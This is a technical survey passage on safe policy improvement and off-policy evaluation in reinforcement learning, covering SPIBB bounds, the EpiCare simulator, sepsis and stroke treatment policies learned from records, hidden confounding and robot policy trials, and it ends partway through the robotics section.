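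To find a threshold that would make the guarantee useful, Scholl and colleagues solved the SPIBB bound for N∧:

N∧ = 32 V_max² ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² )

They used 25 states, 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, δ = 5%, a V_max of about 20 and a margin ζ of 8. The result was 1,832,114 records for each action in each square. (Their printed formula omits the square on V_max. With the square and these rounded inputs, the answer is about 2.07 million, and a V_max of 18.8 would give their figure.)

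Even this threshold would provide only a weak guarantee. The baseline in this test acted at random 20% of the time and had a value of 29.5, so a loss of 8 would leave 21.5, barely above the 20.7 for a boat moving entirely at random. Reducing the margin from 8 to 1 would raise the threshold 64-fold, to about 117 million.

SPIBB can change the policy in a square only if at least two actions there are above the threshold, and the baseline takes each action other than its most likely one 4% of the time. Even if the boat stayed in one square, a second action would need about 46 million steps to reach 1.8 million records. Scholl and colleagues therefore left SPIBB out of their next test, for which they chose settings that would make the guarantees meaningful.

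The tests covered two versions of the repaired Soft-SPIBB, along with DUIPI. One version measures uncertainty with Hoeffding's inequality, and the other uses a bound by Maurer and Pontil that also depends on how much the returns vary. Both versions had a budget ε of 0.01. Since returns range from 0 to 80, they are at most 40 from the midpoint, and the guarantee allows a loss of 0.01 × 40 / 0.05 = 8. DUIPI has no fixed margin, so its guaranteed minimum depends on the data.

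| Steps of data | Soft-SPIBB with Hoeffding, worst 1% of runs | Soft-SPIBB with Maurer–Pontil, worst 1% | Guaranteed minimum for both | DUIPI, worst 1% | Guaranteed minimum for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

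The guarantees held in every run, although the settings allowed them to fail in 1% of runs. Scholl and colleagues suspect that the bounds are too loose. Being this safe made the two Soft-SPIBB versions improve slowly. The best policy is 13.6 points better than the baseline, but with a million steps, the worst runs gained only 2.6 points with Hoeffding's inequality and 5.9 with the Maurer–Pontil bound. Halving the allowed loss to 4 reduced these gains to 1.4 and 3.7.

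DUIPI has the most useful result in the table. With 50,000 steps or fewer, it only removed the baseline's random moves. With 500,000 steps, an average of 4,000 for each action in each square, it guaranteed 37.2, well above 29.5. But the calculation assumes that action values follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between the errors in different estimates. These approximations worked here with plenty of data but may not work in another environment.

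### Reducing the number of records

Much of the SPIBB threshold comes from the factor 2^|S|, which covers every possible set of next states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removed this factor by splitting each transition into a series of steps with two possible outcomes each.

Suppose a treatment can leave a patient stable, in shock or dead. The proof splits this outcome into two steps. The first determines whether the patient is stable, and the second determines whether a patient who isn't stable is in shock or dead. Each step has only two outcomes, so 2^|S| becomes 2², or 4. The steps add intermediate states, but the total is at most |S|²|A|. The logarithm in the bound changes from ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) to ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), so the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. The steps appear only in the proof, so users can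 keep the same algorithm and records and set a lower threshold.

A second version uses the beta distribution to calculate a narrower interval for the answer to each question. Before using the data, it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The formulas give these thresholds for Wet Chicken and for a larger hypothetical problem from the paper. The larger problem has 4 actions, a V_max of 1 and a δ of 10%.

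| Bound | Wet Chicken, loss of 8 | 100 states, loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 2.07 million | 100 million |
| Yes-or-no questions | 1.18 million | 21 million |
| Yes-or-no questions with the beta distribution | 0.87 million | 16 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues say that the questions reduce the required numbers by a factor of ten for about 100 states, but their formula gives a factor of about five. They acknowledge that even the reduced numbers are infeasible.

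They also tested the lower thresholds in three simulated problems, with 1,000 runs for each size of data set. They hand-picked a threshold for the original SPIBB, calculated the loss it allowed, and found the lower thresholds that allowed the same loss. In a 25-state gridworld, the beta version needed about half as much data as the original to begin improving on the baseline. However, the hand-picked thresholds were far too low for a tight guarantee.

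Knowing something about the environment in advance can reduce the amount of data needed by much more. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. SPIBB estimates that chance separately for each square, while the method of Engelen and colleagues combines the records from all squares. The user has to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values.

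Engelen and colleagues also remove some actions before looking at any data. For each state, they calculate the total reward the program could earn even if every uncertain event went against it. If an action would earn less than this even with perfect luck, the best policy will never use it. The calculation requires the rewards and a list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

The tests of both ideas used five games, with 1,024 runs of each experiment. Combining records reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a gridworld and in rock-paper-scissors, where the program played against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced the data needed by up to a factor of 100 in Taxi and Pac-Man but had no effect in the other three games. A more exact way of finding useless actions was too slow. One solver took six hours to establish that a single action could not be removed,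 and another had produced no answer after twelve hours.

Combining records also made some of the worst runs worse, because one bad estimate now affected many states. In three games, some runs ended below the baseline, and the losses were larger than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem in rock-paper-scissors. All the losses were within the guarantee, but in Taxi the guarantee allowed a loss of about 2,895 points, while a successful delivery earns 20 in the usual version of the game.

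These savings do not yet make a tight guarantee practical. If combining records multiplied every count by 100, the lowest Wet Chicken threshold would still require about 8,700 records of each action in each square. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which also used Wet Chicken, describes the amount of data needed for a tight guarantee as prohibitively large.

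### EpiCare, a simulated clinic

In Wet Chicken the program is given the boat's exact position, but a doctor has to infer a patient's condition from symptoms. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates a clinic with this difficulty. It generates imaginary diseases, each with 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and eight symptoms. Each treatment usually works in only one or two of the states, and a patient can have up to eight courses of treatment. The score, which has a maximum of 100, rewards remission and subtracts points for symptoms, treatment costs and adverse events.

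The baseline, called standard care, is a simulated clinician who knows how well each treatment works on average but can't identify the hidden state. If a treatment fails, the clinician lowers their estimate of its value for that patient. They also avoid treatments that would worsen an already severe symptom.

The training data came from a simulated trial that chose each patient's treatment at random at every step, with better treatments more likely. Hargrave and colleagues generated eight diseases with 131,072 patients each. They trained five offline learning algorithms (EDAC, AWAC, TD3+BC, IQL and conservative Q-learning, or CQL). For comparison, they also trained two simpler methods, one that imitates the recorded treatments and a deep Q-network (DQN) with no protection against overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions. None of these methods guarantees performance relative to standard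 care, so the experiment tested whether they would beat it in practice.

| Policy | Average score | Remission | Adverse events per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −0.1 | 47% | 55 |
| Standard care | 39.3 | 72% | 31 |
| EDAC | 2.4 | 47% | 46 |
| AWAC | 17.1 | 55% | 36 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 80% | 31 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 91% | 22 |
| CQL | 78.0 | 95% | 20 |
| Imitation | 18.5 | 59% | 45 |
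| DQN | 75.2 | 94% | 25 |

Three of the five offline algorithms beat standard care on average, and IQL and CQL beat it in all eight diseases. TD3+BC scored 10.6 points in one disease, well below the 34.5 for standard care. An average over several environments can therefore hide a clear failure in one.

The training sets were far larger than the largest real trial of this type, which had 2,876 patients. Hargrave and colleagues repeated the training with fewer patients for the four best methods. DQN beat standard care with the fewest patients, 2,048. With that many patients, DQN scored 52.9 in one disease, compared with 47.8 for standard care, 38.1 for CQL and 25.5 for IQL. With fewer than 256 patients, DQN did worse than random treatment.

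Learning from records of standard care was harder than learning from trial records. When the records for the same disease came from standard care, only CQL and TD3+BC produced policies that beat that care, with scores of 54.3 and 49.5. DQN's score fell from 77.0 with trial records to −59.6. Patients in standard care receive a narrower range of treatments than patients in a trial, so their records contain less evidence about the alternatives. This result comes from one disease, but it matters because safe policy improvement normally starts with records of the baseline.

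### Which evaluations misled

Hargrave and colleagues also tested whether off-policy evaluation could have predicted these scores without running the policies. They applied five methods to another 131,072 simulated patients per disease. Four were forms of importance sampling. The weighted forms divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes the estimates more stable. The per-decision forms weight each reward only by the actions that led up to it. The fifth method, the direct method, predicts returns with a regression model.

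The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in points.

| Evaluation method | EDAC | AWAC | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 32.7 | 4.3 | 81.0 | 37.1 | 37.7 |
| Weighted | 61.4 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision | 35.6 | 4.4 | 112.8 | 38.3 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision | 36.7 | 8.4 | 46.3 | 30.7 | 46.9 |
| Direct method | 23.0 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 106.4 |

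CQL's true advantage over standard care was 39 points, so most of these errors were about as large as the difference a hospital would want to detect, or larger. The direct method predicted a score above the maximum possible score of 100 for every CQL and DQN policy.

The estimates were accurate for AWAC and imitation, the two methods most likely to choose the same treatments as the trial, but both methods scored far below standard care. The best policies chose different treatments from the trial, which made their importance weights very uneven. If a trial assigns each of 16 treatments about equally often, a patient whose first three treatments match the new policy already has a weight of about 4,000.

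Weighted importance sampling was the most accurate method for CQL, with an error of 10.7 points. Its estimates had a correlation of −0.33 with the true scores, but this is weak evidence against it because CQL's average scores were close together, between 75.6 and 80.0. TD3+BC is a better test of ranking because its average scores ranged from 10.6 to 71.3. For TD3+BC, the correlation was 0.12 with weighted importance sampling and 0.71 with the direct method. The direct method could therefore partly rank these policies, although its estimates were off by about 50 points.

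Researchers have continued to use EpiCare. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) trains on records from EpiCare's simulated standard care and warns that the simulator cannot replace clinical validation. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its method in EpiCare and on real intensive-care records of sepsis. The evaluation on the real records includes weighted importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator, which combines importance weights with a model. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a newer benchmark.

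### Missing information and changing conditions

Hargrave and colleagues expect real patients to be harder to treat than simulated ones, so they regard their results as an upper limit on how well these methods would work in practice. When they let patients in the same disease state respond differently to treatment, CQL's average score fell from about 77 to 60.5. The simulators omit many other complications, including some that would break the assumptions behind the guarantees.

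One is a state description that leaves out something important. In Wet Chicken the records include the boat's exact square. Suppose they gave only its distance from the waterfall, not its side of the river. One square back from the edge row, the river's equations give a drifting boat a 29% chance of going over on the turbulent side and a 91% chance on the fast side. If the old policy always kept to the turbulent side, the records would show a risk of 29%, and a million more records would only reduce the algorithm's uncertainty about that number. Under a new policy that drifted on the fast side, the boat would go over about three times as often as predicted. The count threshold would not prevent this, because the action has plenty of records.

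These tests also leave out confounding. Scholl and colleagues' baseline chooses actions based on the recorded state, and EpiCare's simulated trial chooses treatments at random, regardless of the patient's condition. A real doctor may give a stronger drug because a patient looks grey and confused, and the records may mention neither sign. The drug will then seem less effective than it is, because the patients who received it were sicker. A method that passes all 10,000 simulator runs can still make this mistake with real patients.

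The simulated rivers and diseases also stay the same, so these tests never break the assumption that future cases resemble the recorded ones. Researchers could program changes in patients, drugs or equipment into a simulator, but the test would cover only the kinds and sizes of change they had chosen.

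## Learned treatment policies judged on past patient records

A simulator can run a learned policy and show how well it does. With real patients, researchers usually have only records, and most studies follow the same plan:

1. Cut each hospital stay into time steps, and summarise the patient's measurements at each step as a state.
2. Define the treatments as actions, and choose a reward, usually based on survival.
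3. Train a policy on some of the stays.
4. Use other stays to estimate how patients would have done under that policy, and compare this with how they did under their doctors.

Step 4 works only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can confirm this. Researchers have to rely on clinicians to judge whether anything important is missing.

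*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation in which Oberst and Sontag learned a sepsis treatment policy from simulated records and estimated its value in two standard ways, by importance sampling and with a model fitted to the records. Both estimates were too optimistic, and the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

### The AI Clinician

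*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known policy of this kind, the AI Clinician, which was trained on intensive-care records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The program sorted each four-hour period of a patient's stay into one of 750 states and had 25 possible actions, which combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

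Komorowski and colleagues reported that the learned policy had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the policy's. The second result is weak evidence by itself, because a large gap between the two doses may just mean that the patient was unusually hard to treat.

The 2018 paper repeated its analysis 500 times. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that in most of these runs, a policy of never giving any drug also scored higher than the doctors.

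Weighted importance sampling, the evaluation method used, can produce this result when overlap is poor. Suppose 60% of patients are mild cases who never receive the drugs, and 95% of them survive. The other 40% are severe cases who always receive the drugs, and half of them survive. Actual survival is 77%. To evaluate "never treat", the method averages outcomes over only the untreated patients, all of whom are mild cases, so it estimates survival at 95%. Ordinary importance sampling would divide the number of untreated survivors by the total number of patients and give 57%, which at least errs on the side of caution.

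Jeter and colleagues argued that the same problem made the AI Clinician look better than it was. If its recommendations differ from the doctors' decisions in the hardest cases, those cases get almost no weight in its evaluation, but the deaths still count against the doctors. They also built a version with one-hour steps and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the program advised no treatment.

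Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They accepted that the no-drug policy's score was misleading because it came from the healthiest patients. But they thought the same bias was unlikely to explain the AI Clinician's score, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor on average than the doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and that one patient's case was weak evidence.

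Komorowski and colleagues had excluded rare actions as a precaution. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Excluding rare actions is sensible, but it does not ensure enough evidence about whole stays, which lasted about 14 steps on average. Even if doctors chose the recommended action half the time at every step, only about one 14-step stay in 16,000 would match the recommendations throughout.

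The other check was to simulate the doctors' own policy in the fitted model, which predicted 22.47% mortality, compared with an actual figure of 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces mortality under the treatment that generated the data, but it does not test the predictions a new policy depends on, which are for treatments that doctors seldom gave.

Methodologists on both sides seem to accept the criticism about overlap, at least in part. Komorowski and colleagues called off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem" and said the system was far from ready to direct treatment. Three of them had also worked with Gottesman and colleagues on the 2018 paper about evaluation, which appeared before the AI Clinician.

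That earlier paper used records of 19,275 sepsis patients to show how fragile such results can be. In one experiment, which used the same data and learning algorithm throughout, Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 states and learned a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

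They also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm chose an option with almost no recorded failures.

The estimates of policy value varied just as much. The doctors' treatment was worth about 30 points, and about 50 points would have meant that nobody died. A model-based estimate gave the learned policy 70 points. One form of importance sampling that partly relied on the model put the learned policy ahead of the doctors, but a form that did not use the model showed no advantage.

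### OVISS and the decision to start vasopressin

In a later study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the program made a narrower decision each hour, whether to start vasopressin. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add vasopressin as a second vasopressor.

Kalimouttou and colleagues derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals, mostly elsewhere in the United States. Under the rule, 87% of the test patients would have received vasopressin, while doctors had given it to 31%. Patients would also have started the drug while on a lower median dose of norepinephrine, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

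Patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when their care matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The researchers compared the doctor's action with the rule's recommendation in every hour, and weighted the records to balance the recorded differences between patients. Hours when the doctor took no action and the rule recommended none also counted as matches. The odds ratio therefore measures an association between agreement and survival, and does not estimate how many patients would survive if a hospital adopted the rule.

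The study included several checks for confounding, which rule out different things.

| Check | Result | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| E-value | 1.46 | An unrecorded factor too weak to explain the association |
| Adding features of the hospital and unit, in one data set | Odds ratio 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) | Recorded differences between hospitals, but not hidden differences between patients |
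| An outcome the drug should not affect: death in an odd or even hour | Odds ratio 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44) | Some errors in the analysis, but not differences in severity |
| A fixed rule: start two hours after shock begins | Odds ratio 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30) | A large general advantage for patients treated early |

The odd-or-even test is weak because a sicker patient is more likely to die, but no more likely to die in an odd hour than an even one. Hidden severity could therefore completely distort the main result without affecting this test. The fixed-rule test is more informative, though confounding could still be worse for a rule that depends on the patient's condition than for a fixed one.

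An E-value is the smallest strength of association that an unmeasured factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

and a ratio below 1 is inverted first. When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here that gives √0.81 = 0.90, or 1.11 after inversion, and an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor could explain the whole association if it raised the risk of death by 46% and was 46% more common when care departed from the rule.

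This requirement is easy to meet in intensive care. A factor that doubled the risk of death would need to be only 25% more common when care departed from the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that the records lacked the source of infection and the time at which doctors brought it under control, either of which might be a strong enough factor. The published E-value is for the central estimate. For the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, 0.91, it is about 1.27, so an even weaker factor would make the result statistically insignificant.

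The result also depended on design choices. Reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 gave an odds ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The association was not significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. The weights are debatable. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive-care clinicians, notes that the reward gave one point for each hour a patient survived and deducted 20 for death. On these two terms alone, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours would score the same as one who died there after 44 hours.

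### What a large departure from practice does to overlap

A rule that would nearly triple the use of a drug is hard to evaluate from records of doctors who used it sparingly. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and would also have received it under the rule, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the rule specified. If all 2,362 belong to the external data sets, as the totals suggest, about 6,500 other patients would have received the drug under the rule but never did. In that case, fewer than 4% of the patients due to receive it under the rule started it in the specified hour.

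The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on a small group of 338 patients. Doctors may have started vasopressin early in these patients for reasons the records do not show, such as rapid deterioration within the hour. Weighting also gives some of them a very large influence, so the researchers capped the weights. The Bottom Line points out that capping adds bias, whose size is hard to judge without knowing how many weights were affected.

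The learning method had no protection against poor overlap, so it could choose, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given state. SPIBB would have kept the doctors' probabilities for such actions and allowed changes only where the records were plentiful. It would probably have recommended a much smaller but better-supported increase in vasopressin.

The reward comparison has the same difficulty. The rule scored an estimated 31 points more than the doctors overall by weighted importance sampling, with an interval from 15 to 52. In the 628 held-out California patients, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

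### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying importance weights. It learns to predict the total future reward after each action, assuming that the new policy makes all later decisions. Call this prediction Q(s,a). The method starts with a rough guess and repeatedly refits it to the target

r + γ × Σ_a′ π_new(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next recorded state and the sum covers the actions available there. Once the predictions settle, the policy's value is the average prediction over patients' starting states, using the actions the policy would choose.

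In the small hospital, the method would first estimate that 90% of stable patients and 40% of those in shock survive. It would then combine these figures with the 70% chance of being stable after the vasopressor to get the correct 75% survival rate for "always vasopressor". It can estimate the two steps from different groups of patients.

This makes the estimates much less variable than importance sampling, but they depend on the prediction model. If few patients received an action, the model has to extrapolate, and a narrow interval may only mean that it extrapolates in the same way every time. The method does not correct for hidden confounding.

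It also does not correct for testing many candidates on the same data. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained 200 insulin-dosing policies and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound in the test set. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the chosen policy's advantage over doctors at 1.29 points in that test set and 0.39 in patients from other hospitals. Part of the drop may come from differences between hospitals, but picking the best of 200 results would produce a drop even if the hospitals were alike.

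### The Korean stroke registry

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used fitted Q-evaluation on a much larger set of records and then tested whether the apparent benefit would disappear. The data covered 44,894 patients treated for ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked blood vessel) at 20 South Korean hospitals after guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six drug combinations to prevent another stroke, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

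Importance sampling was useless here because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the data, or about 94 patients. Each patient had only two decisions, so long trajectories cannot be the reason. One treatment combination went to 59% of patients and another to only 1.7%. The largest weight was almost a quadrillion, which two decisions can produce only if the estimated probability of a doctor's actual choice was below one in 30 million at least once. An error in the estimated probabilities is more likely than doctors making that choice so rarely.

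Rhee's standard reward was based on disability three months after the stroke, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Fitted Q-evaluation gave the learned policy a gain of 0.0069 over the doctors, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty when patients got worse within 72 hours raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, he trained a model to predict disability from 743 facts recorded before treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation. He then replaced the disability score in the reward with the difference between actual and predicted disability, and did the same for early deterioration.

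| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Disability and early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Adjusted disability | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Adjusted disability, unadjusted deterioration | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
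| Adjusted disability at one year | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

With both parts adjusted, the gain was no longer significant (p = 0.291). The one-year results, from 35,744 of the patients, followed the same pattern. The original gain of +0.0101 was only about 6% of a point on the disability scale, since one point equals 0.167 in these units. Rhee treats a whole point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

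### Why the E-value looked reassuring

The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain it. Rhee explains that E-values deal with factors missing from the records. Severity was in the records but affected the estimate through the reward, so the E-value did not account for it.

A more basic problem is that an E-value is calculated from a risk ratio, but Rhee's outcome was a difference in average reward. He converted it by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. Because the standard error shrinks as the data set grows, the result rises even if the gain stays the same. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and gives alternatives. The same gain has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of his 15 repeated estimates count as independent.

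A common conversion for averages instead divides the difference by the standard deviation of the outcome. For this gain, it gives an E-value of about 1.2. From that value, readers could have seen that a very weak confounder could explain the result, even if no one had thought of the reward.

### How far the stroke result can be trusted

Subtracting the predicted disability lowers the values of the learned policy and the doctors by the same amount, because the prediction depends only on facts known before treatment and both start with the same patients. The subtraction therefore cannot change the true difference between two fixed policies. The fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025 means that either the evaluation had failed to adjust properly for severity or the policies were different, so it does not directly measure confounding.

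Both may have happened. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% when Rhee adjusted the reward. Importance weights do not depend on the reward, so he must have evaluated a different policy. The adjusted reward also left out a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. When he adjusted only disability, the policy looked significantly worse than the doctors, which would be unexpected if the adjustment had simply removed bias.

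The p-values are probably also too small. The t-test assumes independent estimates, but the 15 used here overlap because they come from splitting the same patients into five parts three times. With the more cautious standard error that Rhee used for the E-value, the gain of +0.0101 is only about 2.2 standard errors from zero.

The adjustment could also remove some real benefit. If sicker patients tend to get a better drug, a model that predicts their outcome will include part of the drug's effect in its prediction. Rhee estimates that this removes at most 27% of a true effect. Correcting for a loss that large would raise the adjusted disability result from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still less than 3% of a point on the disability scale.

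Other features of the study limit how far the finding applies. About 98% of the recorded facts were the same at both decisions, so this was almost a one-decision problem. Doctors at these specialist hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, which left little to improve. Rhee excluded about 4,900 patients with no three-month outcome, and their strokes had been more severe on average. The drugs mainly prevent further strokes, and a disability score is a poor measure of that. A separate analysis of recurrent ischaemic strokes found no significant reduction with any of the treatments compared.

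The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that the learned policy would noticeably improve care in these hospitals. It is less clear that including severity in the reward caused the original gain. Even so, in other studies too, a result that changes sign under a reasonable change to the reward does not yet justify changing treatment.

### When the time steps do not match the bedside

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning algorithms expect regular steps, so researchers usually average measurements or carry them forward to fill each interval. Jeter and colleagues showed how this can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one four-hour interval. The data for that interval may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the algorithm may learn to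 give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and described it as a compromise between the available data and the need to capture rapid changes. OVISS used one-hour steps, which reduced the problem but did not remove it, because repeated measurements within an hour were averaged. A blood pressure reading taken after the drug was given could still influence the state in which the doctor seemed to have chosen the drug.

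*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested the effect of such changes in a gridworld and in a diabetes simulator. Policies trained on the regularised records did significantly worse when they ran live. The paper proposes three causes:

- **Invented histories.** The regular version can contain sequences of states and treatments that never happened, as in the vasopressor example.
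- **Wrong expectations about time.** A program that has only ever seen the result of a dose four hours later may have to decide again after 40 minutes.
- **Growing errors.** A poor early decision can put the patient in a state unlike those in the records, where the next decision is likely to be worse.

Frost and colleagues found that standard retrospective evaluation methods could not detect this weakness when the test records had been regularised in the same way as the training records. A held-out test set can reveal results that depend on chance patterns in the training data, but it contains the same distortion. Frost and colleagues recommend methods that keep the natural intervals between decisions.

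### Putting limits on hidden confounding

Analysts can calculate how wrong an estimate could be if an unrecorded factor's influence stayed within a limit, even though they cannot measure the factor's effect. A common approach sets the limit with a number, Γ (gamma). Among patients whose records look the same, the unrecorded factor may multiply or divide a doctor's odds of choosing a treatment by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

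Suppose doctors in the small hospital had chosen treatments partly by how patients looked, rather than more or less at random. As before, half the patients got the vasopressor, and 25% of those patients died. The analyst wants to know what the death rate would have been in the other half on the same drug. The limit on the odds means it would have been between 25% divided by Γ and 25% times Γ.

| Γ | Possible survival under "always vasopressor" | Compared with the doctors' 70% |
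|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | Better |
| 1.2 | 72.5% to 77.1% | Better |
| 1.4 | 70% to 78.6% | At least as good |
| 1.5 | 68.8% to 79.2% | Possibly worse |
| 2 | 62.5% to 81.3% | Possibly much worse |

These ranges ignore chance error, so data from more patients would not narrow them. With no margin, the policy is safe up to a Γ of 1.4. Allowing a two-point margin raises that limit to about 1.56. Whether 1.4 is a reasonable limit is a medical question, and analysts often compare it with the influence of a factor they did record, such as age or blood lactate.

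The problem gets worse with repeated decisions. If a hidden factor can distort the odds by 10% at each of 14 steps, it can distort the weight of a whole stay by a factor of up to 1.1¹⁴, or about 3.8. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) showed that even slight confounding at every decision can badly bias an evaluation. They derived more useful limits for when hidden factors affect only one decision, such as the first treatment on arrival. Kallus and Zhou (2020) derived limits for processes with no fixed end by comparing how often each policy visits each state instead of weighting whole histories.

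Neither assumption holds in every ward. A doctor's impression of a patient may influence the first treatment most, but in septic shock it probably influences later ones too. These methods also assume that the reward and the recorded states are sound, so they would not detect a badly chosen reward or a misleading time step.

### What a confidence interval from records guarantees

A 95% confidence interval from patient records accounts for chance in which patients are in the data. If the analyst has recorded the right factors, correctly estimated how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, and fixed the policy in advance, the interval will contain the policy's true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For the interval to apply to future patients, they and their care must also resemble those in the records.

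If there is hidden confounding, collecting more data can make the interval more misleading. Suppose the true survival rate under "always vasopressor" is 68.8%, the lower figure for a Γ of 1.5, but the estimate from the records is still 75%. With 1,000 patients, a typical interval runs from 71% to 79%, and about nine in ten intervals exclude the true rate. With 100,000 patients, a typical interval runs from 74.6% to 75.4%, and almost all intervals exclude it. A hospital that set δ at 5% would adopt a policy worse than its doctors almost every time.

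This example does not contradict the theorem behind δ, because one of the theorem's assumptions was false. The hospital could not tell from the records whether that assumption held. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of such tools, says the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "is rarely true" and recommends treating most of their results as hypotheses.

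The intervals can still help decide which policies to test in a trial. If a policy shows no worthwhile gain even when the analyst assumes no confounding, as in the adjusted stroke results, a hospital has little reason to test it on patients. OVISS found a larger association, but the rule's advice was far from usual practice and the result was sensitive to the design. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had not shown a significant reduction in deaths, though they did not test this rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside.

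## Comparing robot policies in few physical trials

Hidden confounding is a much smaller problem with robots than with patients, because researchers can run both policies themselves and decide at random which goes next. But they usually run only a few trials, because someone has to put the objects back each time and large policies are slow to compute their actions. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 60 trials as the usual range, and *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) still describes 20 to 30 as common.

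Many of these policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. Evaluators compare a policy's success rate with that of a baseline, typically an earlier version or a simpler policy.

### How little a few dozen attempts can show

If a policy succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 46% to 74%. For success rates near 50%, the margin of error after n attempts is roughly 1/√n, so it is still about 10 percentage points after 100 attempts.

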